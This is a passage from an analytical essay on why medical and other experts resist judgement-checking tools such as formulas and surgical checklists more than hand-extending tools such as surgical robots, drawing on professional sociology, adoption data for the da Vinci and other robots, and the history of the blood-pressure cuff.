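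The fifth explanation is a general dislike of machines that outthink people. Grove and Meehl noticed that computer victories over chess grandmasters sometimes bothered people who were not chess masters, so wounded pride cannot be the whole explanation. If this explanation is right, experts should take advice from a colleague or a printed table more readily than the same advice from a computer. The surgeons who threw out the checklist must have had some other objection, because it was on paper.

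Grove and Meehl thought that poor education was probably the largest cause. They wrote that many psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers did not know that anyone had compared the two methods. They doubted that more than two dozen American psychology departments strongly taught clinicians to demand experimental or statistical proof. This explanation does not depend on fear or vanity, and it is the easiest to test, because a university can teach the evidence and see whether its graduates use formulas. The 2009 survey of psychologists was not such a test, because students who already liked statistics may have chosen programmes that taught more of it.

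Poor education could also explain why experts resist tools that second-guess their judgement more than tools that extend their hands. A surgeon can see that a robotic arm holds still, but needs some statistics to believe that a tool that questions decisions reduces complications, since no single surgeon would notice the fall. Poor education explains less well why some surgeons know and accept the trial results and still object.

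### Control over the work

*The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) sets out the sociologist Eliot Freidson's theory that a profession differs from other occupations in controlling its own work. Formal institutions protect it from "competition, intervention, evaluation, and direction by others". Doctors direct and evaluate the work of nurses, for example, but nurses have no formal authority to evaluate doctors. American doctors won this freedom around 1910 in exchange for promising good care, and it left them to regulate themselves. Freidson believed that this freedom had also made doctors insular and too sure of their own reliability, and he blamed the arrangement rather than the people who entered the profession.

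A nurse who reads a checklist to a surgeon reverses their usual roles for two minutes. Under Freidson's theory, surgeons therefore have a reason to object even if the checklist works and nobody's job is in danger.

The sociologists Jamous and Peloille, who studied reforms of French university hospitals, offered a reason why written rules in particular might threaten a profession. As *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* (Traynor, Boland and Buus, 2010) describes, they divided work into *technicality*, which people can write down as rules, and *indeterminacy*, which depends on tacit judgement, and argued that professional work has an unusually high ratio of indeterminacy to technicality. If doctors say they follow published rules, managers can read the rules and take control, but people without medical training can claim to judge equally well if doctors say they rely on private judgement. So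 a profession needs some rules, and might even welcome more if outsiders had begun to think of its work as guesswork.

Traynor and colleagues looked for this balance among 26 nurses in London, who discussed their decisions in three groups. The nurses said that both guidelines and intuition influenced them. When someone leaned too far towards intuition, others pulled the discussion back, and one nurse called instinct "quite dangerous" as a basis for a clinical decision. But they relied on their own experience to make the final decision, which allowed them to use guidelines without treating them as binding.

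This is evidence about how nurses talk, and the researchers did not try to find out how the nurses decided. Other sociologists had criticised Jamous and Peloille for a similar problem, that their ratio might describe professional work or only what professionals say about it. The difference matters for predicting resistance, because if a formula already matches a doctor's judgement, the work was never as indeterminate as the doctor claimed. The formula then threatens that claim rather than the quality of the work.

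The sociologist Andrew Abbott connected a profession's claims more closely to particular tasks. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis classifies the problem and treatment acts on it. Inference is the reasoning between them when the diagnosis does not make the right treatment obvious, and Abbott considered it the most distinctively professional part. Abstract knowledge makes this reasoning possible and lets a profession take over new work. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his claim that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks".

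Abbott's division suggests that experts might resist tools that codify judgement because such tools weaken their profession's claim to its work, whereas tools that extend the hand strengthen that claim. A formula that turns symptoms into a prognosis does some of the inference, so a hospital could give that part of the job to someone cheaper. A surgical robot helps with treatment after the surgeon has done the inference, and may allow surgeons to take on operations that were previously too difficult.

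Heart-rhythm specialists seem to gain from new tools in roughly this way. University of Arizona's *Sociologist Explores How Doctors Maintain Their Authority* (2021) describes fieldwork that Daniel Menchik began among them in 2005. Colleagues referred complex cases to the specialists who set the field's standards, who might use the newest technologies. Even unsuccessful cases benefited the profession by bringing research and status. Menchik was surprised to see a company's representative teaching an experienced physician at the bedside, but came to see it as a normal way for doctors to keep up. These doctors apparently accepted an outsider's help with technique. Menchik's account doesn't cover how they received software that questioned their decisions, so it supports only half of the prediction.

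Sociologists disagree about whether codifying judgement weakens a profession. Marie Haug argued that computer algorithms for assessing symptoms were eroding medicine's monopoly on its knowledge. Freidson replied that doctors decide what goes into the computer and are the people equipped to interpret what comes out. If Freidson is right, a profession should accept rules written by its own members and resist the same rules from outsiders. If Haug is right, it should matter much less who wrote the rules, because outsiders can use them either way. The Oregon psychologists' adoption of their own admissions formula fits Freidson's account better.

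Freidson also distinguished the freedom of a profession from the freedom of each member. Senior doctors who write a guideline keep medicine in charge of itself, but they take some discretion away from other doctors. Leaders of a profession may therefore endorse a tool that ordinary members dislike. Junior members may like it for their own reasons. *'It's complicated'* (Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver, 2021) cites a study in which standard procedures eased young lawyers' anxiety about ambiguous work. A similar effect could help explain why junior doctors view decision support more favourably than senior ones. More recent training could also explain it, so the age difference does not show whether autonomy or education is the better explanation.

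Professionals who cannot refuse a tool may take it over instead. Alvehus and colleagues describe accountants who simultaneously copied, revised, rejected and worked around a new personnel-management system. They argue that professionals often influence both what a control system measures and how people interpret the results, so that outsiders never get close to the work. A surgical team that fills in every box without stopping to listen would be doing much the same.

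The autonomy explanation is hard to test because it can explain both refusal and adoption. Surgeons who refuse a checklist can be described as defending their autonomy, and those who adopt it as defending it more subtly. The explanation is useful only if it specifies beforehand where each response should occur. A reasonable version predicts that experts will refuse openly where refusing has few consequences, and comply in name only where an employer or regulator insists.

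### Distrust from outside

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions that accept strict limits on their own judgement usually do so because outsiders distrust them. Porter's *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) gives the example of American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures alone could mislead investors, and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories instead, because they feared investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants set up their own standards board to prevent a government agency from dictating everything to them. British actuaries had more success in the nineteenth century, when they resisted pressure to spell out the criteria behind their decisions.

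The US Army Corps of Engineers had a similar experience with cost-benefit analysis. A 1936 law required it to show that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Members of Congress who wanted projects in their districts rarely examined the figures closely, but power companies and railways did, because public dams and canals competed with them. The Corps also fought a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them should build a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies calculated benefits differently and reached contradictory results. After more than a decade of public fighting, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another dispute, although both agencies would lose some freedom in planning.

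Porter's argument predicts that professions will use more rules when outsiders start to challenge them, even if the rules have not become more accurate. The argument would be wrong if scrutiny increased and professionals kept deciding as before. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists fit the prediction fairly well. They write for courts, where opposing lawyers can attack their conclusions, and they often said they used structured tools to make an assessment more credible. The argument also predicts that surgeons will resist checks longer while the public trusts them, and adopt checks faster after a scandal.

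Porter explains differences between professions better than differences between tools. A surgical robot doesn't reassure anyone who suspects that a surgeon is operating on the wrong patients, so distrust gives a hospital no particular reason to buy one. But his examples show that a check can be popular with people whose own work it doesn't check. Mental tests gave school principals more authority over teachers, and statistical tests of treatments helped regulators control drug companies and limit doctors' discretion.

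### When resistance is reasonable

Experts may also resist a tool because it works poorly, is slow or misses something they can see. A threatened self-image is not needed to explain why a doctor dismisses a warning that is usually irrelevant.

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works. In 1986 his team investigated how commanders of fire crews choose a plan under pressure. The researchers expected them to compare two options, but the commanders usually considered only one. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't fix the first.

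Other researchers found similar skill among nurses caring for newborn babies, who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive but at first could not say how. When the researchers asked detailed questions about particular babies, the nurses described a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula that used only the published signs would have missed part of what the nurses knew.

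The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that they expected to disagree but mostly did not. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough chance to learn them. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Public information about a company is much less useful for predicting its share price, because the price already reflects it.

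Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

The two conditions apply to tasks more than to whole professions. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. If resistance is reasonable, the same auditor should reject a tool for judging receivables and welcome one for detecting fraud.

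Clinical psychologists don't fit this explanation well. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, put them among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly, along with stockbrokers and college admissions officers. They should have been among the first to accept formulas, but most of them weren't. One possible reason, which Kahneman and Klein suggest, is that sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. A psychologist may therefore reject a formula because they sincerely but mistakenly believe it is worse. Sincere resistance should be about as common where intuition is bad as where it is good, whereas reasonable resistance should be more common where intuition is good.

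Klein and other researchers who study expert intuition also doubt that universal rules can work in complicated situations. In *Why Expertise Matters* (2017), Klein, Shneiderman and two colleagues defend experts more generally against challenges from five research communities, including those that study evidence-based practice and computer science. In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), the Dutch sociologist Marc Berg argued that a decision tool works in a hospital only after staff have adapted the tool and their routines to each other. A good tool might therefore fail in a ward that had no chance to adapt it.

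One of the London nurses gave an example of a rule that seemed to miss the context. National guidelines advised against cooling a child by sponging with lukewarm water, but parents sometimes asked for it. The nurse felt unable to forbid it, and she also thought it worked. Her first reason was the parents' wishes, which the guideline may have left out. Her second was that she trusted her own impression over the guideline. An observer who recorded only that she had departed from the guideline could not tell which reason had mattered more.

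Intuition gives experts less reason to resist checklists. A surgeon who forgets to order antibiotics has had a lapse of memory, which experience with similar patients can't justify. Surgeons might still reasonably resist a checklist that took too long or included irrelevant steps, but they should then welcome a shorter, better version.

### Two cases that separate the explanations

If experts resist a manipulation aid that makes a prized manual skill common, being second-guessed is not their only objection, and self-image or fear of unemployment becomes a better explanation. Tools that check someone else's work help distinguish the self-image explanation from the one based on professional autonomy. A tool that finds radiologists' mistakes should not threaten a surgeon's self-image. But if managers use the tool to judge radiologists, Freidson's theory predicts that surgeons will object too,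 because outsiders are evaluating doctors. It also predicts that surgeons will be happy for doctors to use a similar tool on nurses.

| Explanation | It is wrong if | Aid that threatens a valued manual skill | Tool that checks somebody else's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of unemployment | Experts with safe jobs resist as much | Resist if it reduces the need for experts | Accept |
| Self-image | Experts resist as much on tasks they take no pride in | Resist | Accept |
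| Attachment to theory | Experts with no theory at stake resist as much | Accept | Resist if it ignores their theory |
| Belief that formulas dehumanise | Experts resist as much when the case is not a person | Accept | Resist if it judges people |
| Dislike of machines that outthink people | Experts resist the same advice as much on paper or from a colleague | Accept | Resist if it is a computer |
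| Poor education | Teaching the evidence does not increase use | Accept if the benefit is visible | Resist if the benefit is only statistical |
| Professional autonomy | Experts resist their own profession's rules as much as outsiders' rules | Accept unless it lets another occupation do the work | Accept for subordinates; resist if outsiders check colleagues |
| Distrust from outside | Scrutiny rises and the use of rules does not | No clear prediction | Supervisors and regulators accept; those checked resist until distrust forces them |
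| Reasonable resistance | Experts resist accurate, quick tools as much as poor ones | Accept if results improve | Accept if it is accurate |

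## How surgical robots and earlier instruments spread

Surgical robots are the main evidence that experts welcome tools that extend their hands, and Gawande's contrast with the checklist depends on them. The best known is the da Vinci, which the American company Intuitive Surgical makes for operations inside the abdomen, pelvis and chest. It spread quickly, mostly before anyone had good evidence that patients did better with it. Many surgeons still refused to use it. A century earlier, doctors had also objected to a much simpler instrument, the blood-pressure cuff.

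### How the da Vinci works

In ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, a surgeon works long instruments through small cuts while watching a screen. The instruments pivot where they enter the skin, so the tip goes left when the hand goes right. With the da Vinci robot, a computer tracks the surgeon's hand movements at a console and moves the instrument tips in the same direction as the hands. It also filters out tremor and can scale movements down. At a ratio of three to one, the tip moves one centimetre for every three the hand moves.

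*Facilitators and Barriers to Adopting Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (BenMessaoud, Kharrazi and MacDorman, 2011) lists among the disadvantages of surgical robots the loss of touch, the bulk of the equipment, the long set-up and training, and an average price of about $1.5 million.

### How far it has spread

The first big market for surgical robots was the removal of cancerous prostates. American surgeons did about 9,000 of these operations by robot in 2004 and 58,000 in 2008, roughly two thirds of that year's total, according to *Tracking the Rise of Robotic Surgery for Prostate Cancer* in the US National Cancer Institute's *NCI Cancer Bulletin*. Kolata (2010) reported in *The New York Times* that the share reached 86% in 2009, based on the robot maker's count.

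General surgeons adopted robots later. University of Michigan IHPI's *Rise of the Robots* describes a study of 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2018. Truveta's *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026) adds more recent data from more than a million American operations.

| Operation | Share done by robot at the start | Share done by robot at the end |
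|---|---|---|
| All general surgery, Michigan | 1.8% (2012) | 15.1% (2018) |
| Groin hernia repair, Michigan | 0.7% (2012) | 28.8% (2018) |
| Gallbladder removal, Michigan | 2.5% (2012) | 7.5% (2018) |
| Keyhole groin hernia repair, US | 33.4% (2018) | 54.8% (2025) |
| Keyhole gallbladder removal, US | 4.9% (2018) | 33.1% (2025) |
| Keyhole removal of the womb, US | 39.4% (2018) | 50.6% (2025) |

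The Michigan percentages include open operations in the total and the national ones do not, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, but both move in the same direction.

Intuitive reports that surgeons worldwide performed about 3,153,000 operations with its da Vinci systems in 2025, 18% more than the year before. Hospitals had 11,710 of the machines by the end of June 2026 (Intuitive, July 2026). They took another 546 in the following quarter, when surgeons were doing more than 10,000 operations a day with them (24/7 Wall St., *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026*, 2026).

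These figures mostly measure uptake. The robot's record is less impressive when use is measured as a share of the occasions when surgeons could have used it. At 23 Michigan hospitals that got their first robot during the study, surgeons used it in 3.1% of general operations in the first year and 13.1% in the fourth, averaging 8.8% over the four years. Kouri and colleagues found a pooled figure of 34.2% for voluntary decision support.

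The comparison is rough because many operations do not suit a robot, one machine can treat only one patient at a time, and surgeons need months of practice before they can use it. Still, the two percentages alone do not support the expectation that the robot would be the more popular tool.

### What anyone knew about the results

Most American prostate surgeons switched to the robot before any randomised trial had compared it with open surgery. The largest comparison, a study of Medicare patients by Jim Hu and colleagues that Kolata describes, included 6,899 men who had open surgery and 1,938 who had keyhole surgery, many of them by robot. The keyhole patients left hospital sooner, needed fewer transfusions and had fewer surgical complications, but they had more incontinence and impotence. The study was not randomised, and Medicare's records did not show which keyhole operations had involved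 a robot.

Ash Tewari, a New York surgeon who did nearly 600 robotic prostate operations a year, had approval for a randomised trial, but it never started because too few patients would accept the chance of surgery without the robot. In 2011 NCI Cancer Bulletin reported agreement that patients lost less blood and went home earlier after robotic surgery than after open surgery. It found no clear answer on cancer control, urinary control or sexual function. *Robot Assisted Prostate Cancer Surgery Compares Favorably to Other Surgical Techniques* (2012), a statement from Tewari's own hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian, then reported that a pooled analysis he led had concluded that the robot's results were at least as good as those of other surgical methods.

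John Yaxley and colleagues in Brisbane eventually randomised about 300 men between robotic and open surgery. They reported in 2016 that urinary and sexual function were about the same in both groups after 12 weeks. By then, American surgeons had been using robots for the large majority of these operations for seven years.

For hernias and gallbladders, the relevant comparison is between the robot and ordinary keyhole surgery. According to Truveta's summary of the research, complications and readmissions are similar, some studies find less blood loss with the robot, and nearly all find longer operations and higher costs. Michigan surgeons seem to have used the robot largely in place of ordinary keyhole surgery. In hospitals that acquired a robot, the share of operations done by ordinary keyhole surgery had been growing by 1.3 percentage points a year, and afterwards it shrank by 0.3 points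 a year.

Some patients probably do benefit from robotic surgery. Warner Huh, a gynaecological cancer surgeon in Alabama, told NCI Cancer Bulletin that very obese women used to need open surgery and four or five days in hospital, but now often went home within 24 hours. He said complications had fallen from 5–10% to 1–2%. This is one surgeon's account of one centre, but the evidence for rectal cancer is stronger. Qingyang Feng and colleagues randomised more than 1,000 Chinese patients and reported in 2025 that the cancer came back locally within three years in 1.6% of patients who had robotic surgery and 4.0% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery.

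But uptake did not closely follow the likely benefit. In Michigan, robot use grew fastest in hernia repair, where there was little reason to expect the robot to help, and rose only from 2.1% to 3.9% in complex cancer operations. If surgeons accepted tools only when the evidence was good, the pattern should have been nearly the opposite. It fits better with the idea that experts trust benefits they can see for themselves.

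### Surgeons' wishes and everyone else's

The spread of surgical robots is evidence of surgeons' preferences only to the extent that surgeons wanted them. In prostate surgery, much of the pressure to adopt the robot came from patients and hospitals. Jeffrey Cadeddu, a Dallas surgeon trained in ordinary keyhole surgery, told Kolata that patients would ask whether he used the robot and, when he said no, thank him and leave. He eventually offered it. "The battle is lost," he said. "Marketing is driving the case here."

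Hospitals marketed robotic surgery heavily. NCI Cancer Bulletin describes a study of 400 hospital websites, of which 37% featured robotic surgery on the home page and 61% used stock text from the manufacturer. Nearly a third carried the unproven claim that the robot controlled cancer better. KevinMD's *Does robotic surgery for prostate cancer help patients?* (2009) reports that the researchers behind the Medicare study also thought aggressive marketing had helped to drive the change. The marketing worked for hospitals that bought a robot, which did more prostate operations while the others did fewer. A surgeon in such a market might take up the robot just to keep a practice going.

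Payment explains less of the spread, because American insurers paid the same for a robotic operation as for an ordinary keyhole one, although each robotic operation used about $2,000 of disposable equipment. Bonner, Thumma and colleagues (2023) tested whether higher-paying insurers had driven the increase in *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients*. Private insurers pay hospitals on average more than twice what Medicare pays, yet between 2010 and 2018 the robotic share of four common operations rose to 9.2% for privately insured patients and 11.9% for Medicare patients. This is good evidence that surgeons were not choosing the robot case by case for the fee. Hospitals could still have bought the robots because private insurers paid more, and then used them for all patients.

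A hospital that has bought a robot also has a reason to keep it busy. Michael Barry, a Boston doctor who worked on the Medicare study, made this point to Kolata when a machine cost $1.39 million and its service contract $140,000 a year. Hospitals may now feel less of that pressure when they first get a robot. Of the 468 machines that Intuitive placed in the second quarter of 2026, 254 went out on operating leases, and 131 of those leases tied the hospital's payments to use. Such a lease is less risky for the hospital, so a new placement today is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than a purchase was in 2010.

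Even so, many surgeons wanted the robot for its own sake. The users whom BenMessaoud and colleagues interviewed liked the view, the precision and the posture it allowed, and most said that operating with it was fun. A technical representative from the manufacturer was on site most of the time or a phone call away, which is support that few makers of checklists can offer. In prostate surgery, the robot also let surgeons who had only done open operations work through small cuts, which most surgeons could not do well before. The ordinary keyhole technique was so difficult that, by one estimate, American surgeons used it for less than 1% of prostate removals.

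### Surgeons who refused the robot

BenMessaoud and colleagues started from the observation that many surgeons resisted the robot. They interviewed 21 surgeons, both users and non-users, and sorted their remarks into those for and against adopting it.

The non-users mostly agreed that the robot was useful. Of their 160 comments on its usefulness, 99 were favourable and 43 unfavourable. The difficulty of using it put them off, drawing 62 unfavourable comments and five favourable ones. They were also negative about whether they had the means to use it (42 unfavourable comments out of 55). The users were evenly divided about ease of use. The non-users therefore had fairly ordinary reasons for refusing a tool that extends their hands, much like the reasons doctors give for ignoring a clumsy warning system.

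None of the non-users' comments concerned their image. This is weak evidence that pride played no part, because people rarely volunteer that a new tool hurts their pride, and 21 surgeons from the robot's first decade cannot represent the whole profession. But the interviews do show that a tool can provoke considerable resistance without second-guessing anyone. Any claim that judgement-checking tools meet *more* resistance has to use that level as its baseline.

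Some of the loudest critics were surgeons who excelled at a rival technique. William Catalona, a leading open prostate surgeon, compared the robot to the emperor's new clothes in *Robotic Prostatectomy* (2009) and warned that it could set back prostate cancer treatment by years. In *More Hype Than Substance in Laparoscopic and Robotic Techniques*, he cited a Duke University study in which robotic patients were 4.45 times as likely as open-surgery ones to regret their choice, possibly because they had expected more of something new. Herbert Lepor, who had done more than 4,000 open operations, told Kolata that the robot had to be better to justify its cost and learning curve.

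These surgeons had a reasonable argument, and the Brisbane trial later supported part of it. They also had the most to lose if patients stopped caring about skill in open surgery. Nobody can tell from their arguments alone which mattered more to them, because a surgeon with excellent results by hand has both a better reason to doubt the robot and more pride at stake.

### Heart specialists with "good hands"

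The sociologist Daniel Menchik's work on heart-rhythm specialists gives a closer look at pride in a manual skill. These specialists treat irregular heartbeats by threading a thin tube, or catheter, through a blood vessel into the heart and destroying small patches of tissue. Doing this by hand takes fine control. The company Stereotaxis sells a robot that steers the catheter with magnets outside the patient's body. Hardner (2026) quotes a description of a doctor doing the whole procedure in socks, using three pedals, a keyboard and a computer mouse, while only one nurse went back and forth to the patient.

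For *Moving from Adoption to Use* (2020), Menchik interviewed 25 cardiologists who had to decide whether to use a robot that administrators had bought. Their standing among colleagues rested partly on having "good hands". In *Automating Expert Labor in Medicine* (2022), Menchik found that the rank and file used the robot more than the elite did, and suggested that some doctors may see automation as a way to rise in status. The elite were probably less keen because controlling the robot with a mouse reduces the advantage of exceptional manual skill.

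Fear of losing their jobs can hardly explain why the elite resisted the robot. Menchik says in an interview with Knight (2022), in *The Field of Cardiac EP*, that experts have much more secure jobs than factory workers and much more choice about what they use. Some of the elite had also helped manufacturers develop new equipment, so they were not hostile to it in general. *Investigating workload and usability of remote magnetic navigation for catheter ablation* associates catheter robots with less exposure to X-rays, steadier catheters and better access to awkward parts of the heart. The elite took the most complicated cases, so they might have used the robot more if need alone had determined its use.

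There are other explanations. Menchik found that the robot did not make procedures more efficient, so a doctor who is already fast by hand may find it a nuisance. The 25 cardiologists' decisions also reflected habits they had formed where they trained and how they divided work with colleagues. *Interdependent Career Types and Divergent Standpoints on the Use of Advanced Technology* (Menchik, 2017) followed use over five years and found that doctors who kept using the robot differed from those who gave it up in their concern for reputation, but also in their appetite for risk and in how they wanted to use their bodies; some people would rather sit at a screen than stand for hours in a lead apron.

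Status is one plausible cause among several, but the pattern fits poorly with a simple rule that experts welcome whatever extends their hands. A heart-rhythm specialist who invited Menchik to study the field said, "we're rejecting technology all the time!" In KevinMD's *How robotics are transforming the next generation of vascular care* (2025), the head of a company that makes catheter robots said that procedures inside blood vessels still used essentially no robots, although orthopaedic surgeons had widely adopted theirs.

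### Robodoc, Sedasys and Mako

If experts resist tools that threaten a prized manual skill, they should most strongly resist machines that do the skilled part themselves. An early test was Robodoc, which engineers and surgeons in California developed to hollow out the thigh bone for a hip implant. It first operated on a patient in 1992. The surgeon planned the cavity on a scan and exposed the bone, then stood by with a stop button while the machine milled alone.

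German surgeons accepted this and used Robodoc on thousands of patients in the 1990s. Poor results then turned opinion against it. In a randomised trial that Matthias Honl and colleagues reported in 2003, the machine failed in 13 of 74 operations and the surgeon had to finish by hand. Among the other 61 robotic patients, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 whose surgeons had worked manually. Patients sued over damaged muscles, and German hospitals stopped using the machine. The FDA did not clear Robodoc until 2008, so American surgeons had no chance to show a preference before then. The bone-milling robot in Lee and colleagues' classification is descended from Robodoc.

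Robodoc therefore counts against the idea that surgeons will always defend a manual skill. Perhaps few orthopaedic surgeons took special pride in hollowing out a bone, or planning the cut and exposing the joint left them enough to be proud of. Reasonable resistance explains the German episode well, since surgeons accepted the machine while it looked accurate and dropped it when it injured people.

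Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys took over a task from someone other than its user. It gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies, monitored their breathing and alertness, and reduced or stopped the drug when it detected trouble. With it, a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate healthy patients for far less than an anaesthetist would charge. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it. The FDA first refused to approve it, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine in 2016 after poor sales.

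Sedasys made decisions in the anaesthetist's place, so it was neither a tool that second-guesses experts' judgement nor one that extends their hands. Fear of unemployment and Abbott's theory of professions competing for tasks both predict that anaesthetists would object and that gastroenterologists, who stood to gain, would not. Anaesthetists did object. The evidence on gastroenterologists is less clear, since they were the natural customers but too few of their departments bought it. One reason may be that Sedasys provided only light to moderate sedation, and many gastroenterologists had become used to patients who were deeply asleep.

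Mako, an orthopaedic robot that the company Stryker bought in 2013, limits where the surgeon can cut. Before a knee or hip replacement, the surgeon approves a three-dimensional plan of which bone to remove. During the operation, the surgeon holds a saw attached to a robotic arm, which resists or stops the saw at the edge of the planned area. A surgeon who wants to cut elsewhere has to change the plan first.

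Orthopaedic surgeons have used the Mako robot in more than a million operations, so they evidently do not mind a machine that physically stops them. Mako enforces the surgeon's own earlier decision, much as a checklist guards against slips from a standard the surgeon already accepts. But no nurse reads out Mako's boundary in front of the team, and Stryker puts sales effort behind the robot because it sells Mako together with the implants it fits. This suggests that surgeons may object less to being corrected than to who corrects them, although the sales effort may also have helped Mako spread.

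The distinction between tools that extend surgeons' hands and tools that second-guess their judgement will become harder to keep. *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* (George, 2026) describes robots that began as mechanical extensions of the hands and are acquiring software that identifies tissue and makes recommendations. The robots also record video, instrument movements and the timing of each step, which raises the same worries about evidence as dedicated operating-room recorders. Surgeons who like a robot that only follows their movements may feel differently once its recommendations conflict with their judgement.

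### The trained finger

Doctors argued about instruments long before robots existed. Olson (2009), in *Robotic Surgery, Human Fallibility, and the Politics of Care*, recounts that physicians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were supposed to look and ask questions, and thought tools fit only for the trades and for humbler branches of medicine such as surgery. In the nineteenth century doctors came to trust their own senses more than the patient's story, and then had to decide what to make of devices that improved on those senses. The stethoscope amplified sound, and a doctor could become highly skilled at listening through it, whereas the thermometer replaced the doctor's sense of touch with a number.

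*Losing Touch* (Hughes Evans, 1993) recounts the resistance to the blood-pressure cuff, which threatened to replace the physician's finger on the pulse. Experienced physicians could judge by touch how hard and full a pulse was, a skill that took years to learn. When practical cuffs arrived around 1900, critics complained that doctors who relied on them would let their sense of touch grow dull. The surgeon Harvey Cushing brought a cuff back from Italy in 1901 and urged American surgeons to measure blood pressure during operations, but a committee at Harvard decided that the trained finger was more useful.

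A blood pressure cuff supplies a fact, as a questionnaire does for a psychologist. It does not show a doctor what is wrong with the patient or what to do, so it is not fully a judgement-checking tool, and it does not carry out decisions either. Yet it drew the same complaint that decision support draws now, that experts who rely on it will lose their skill. A psychologist still has to interpret a questionnaire's scores, but for physicians who read the pulse, much of the skill lay in getting the fact. With the cuff, anyone who could pump a rubber bulb and watch a gauge could do that part, including a nurse.

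Early cuffs could mislead, and nobody yet knew what a normal reading was, so the critics' objections were not just vanity. Outsiders helped settle the matter, much as Porter's argument would predict. American life insurers began asking for blood-pressure readings before the First World War because, when deciding whether to insure a stranger, they could compare numbers from many doctors but not those doctors' impressions of a pulse.

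### The skill at stake

The catheter robot threatened a manual skill, and the cuff threatened one that combined touch with diagnosis. In each case, some of the most skilled practitioners were reluctant to adopt the tool. Catalona's attack on the da Vinci also fits this pattern. Experts' resistance may therefore depend mainly on whether a tool makes a prized skill common, whether or not that skill is manual.

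This would also explain much of the da Vinci's success. The robot devalued some skills but created a new one. Tewari and others told Kolata that a surgeon needs 200 to 300 operations to become highly proficient with it. Ambitious surgeons could become known for robotic surgery, as doctors had once become known for their skill with a stethoscope. Within a few years, a trainee might never have valued the old skills. At one large research hospital, Olson watched young surgeons who had trained mostly on keyhole and robotic methods look forward to an open kidney operation as a novelty.

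The evidence that pride drives resistance is thinner than the evidence on uptake. It consists mainly of a few vocal surgeons, one sociologist's studies of one specialty and an episode from a century ago, and the surgeons who accepted Robodoc count against it. If pride is the cause, tools that second-guess judgement might well meet more resistance on average, because most experts probably take more pride in their judgement than in anything else they do. But the reason would be pride rather than the second-guessing itself. A tool that checked a judgement nobody was proud of should therefore meet little resistance, which was not always true of the surgical checklist.

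## Trials and observation of surgical checklists

Whether surgeons had good reason to resist the surgical checklist depends partly on whether it works, and researchers still disagree about that.

### What the checklist requires

The team works through the checklist aloud at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent and operation site, and check for allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each raise any concerns about the case, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needle, sponge or instrument is missing and that any specimen is labelled with the right name. The team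 then discusses the patient's recovery.

The World Health Organization's instructions put one person in charge of the checklist, often the nurse who fetches supplies during the operation. That person can hold up the operation until the team completes a step. The instructions warn that doing so might irritate colleagues.

### Why pilots accept checklists

The idea of a surgical checklist came from aviation. In October 1935 Boeing's new bomber, the Model 299, crashed during a US Army trial in Ohio, killing two men. The pilot, who was highly experienced, had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. In Gawande's account, Army test pilots responded by writing a checklist short enough for an index card, and then flew the aircraft 1.8 million miles without an accident.

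Pilots accept checklists, perhaps because a forgotten step could kill them along with their passengers. But that danger does not guarantee that a crew will use one. In 1987 an airliner crew in Detroit skipped the checklist that covered the wing flaps and took off with them retracted. The crash killed 156 people.

Employers' authority probably matters too. Airlines write checklists into their procedures, test pilots on them in simulators and can ground anyone who ignores them. Many surgeons are not employees of the hospitals where they operate, so managers have less power over them. Pilots also use checklists from their first lessons, while a surgeon who was 55 in 2009 had operated for decades without this one.

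These explanations are hard to separate because the danger, the employer and the training all apply to pilots. Pilots have also resisted some attempts to change how they work. When airlines began teaching captains to listen to junior crew, around 1980, some captains dismissed the courses as "charm school". They already accepted checklists but objected to training that affected their authority. Surgeons may have made a similar distinction. Allard, Bleakley and colleagues (2011), in *Pre-surgery briefings and safety climate in the operating theatre*, note that team briefings are standard in aviation but that surgery has resisted them. Yet doctors did use some checklists before 2009, mostly for operating equipment or as part of specific treatment procedures, according to *Checklists* (2009), a review in a critical care journal.

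Cockpit checklists are also easier to use. Catchpole (2015) describes the 13 checklists for an Airbus A319, which fit on one folded sheet. They average seven tasks, each described in three words at most, and a pilot usually confirms a task with a single word. Pilots have no boxes to tick and nothing to sign. The surgical checklist requires several busy people to stop and talk to each other, and many hospitals also require a form.

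### Infections in Michigan

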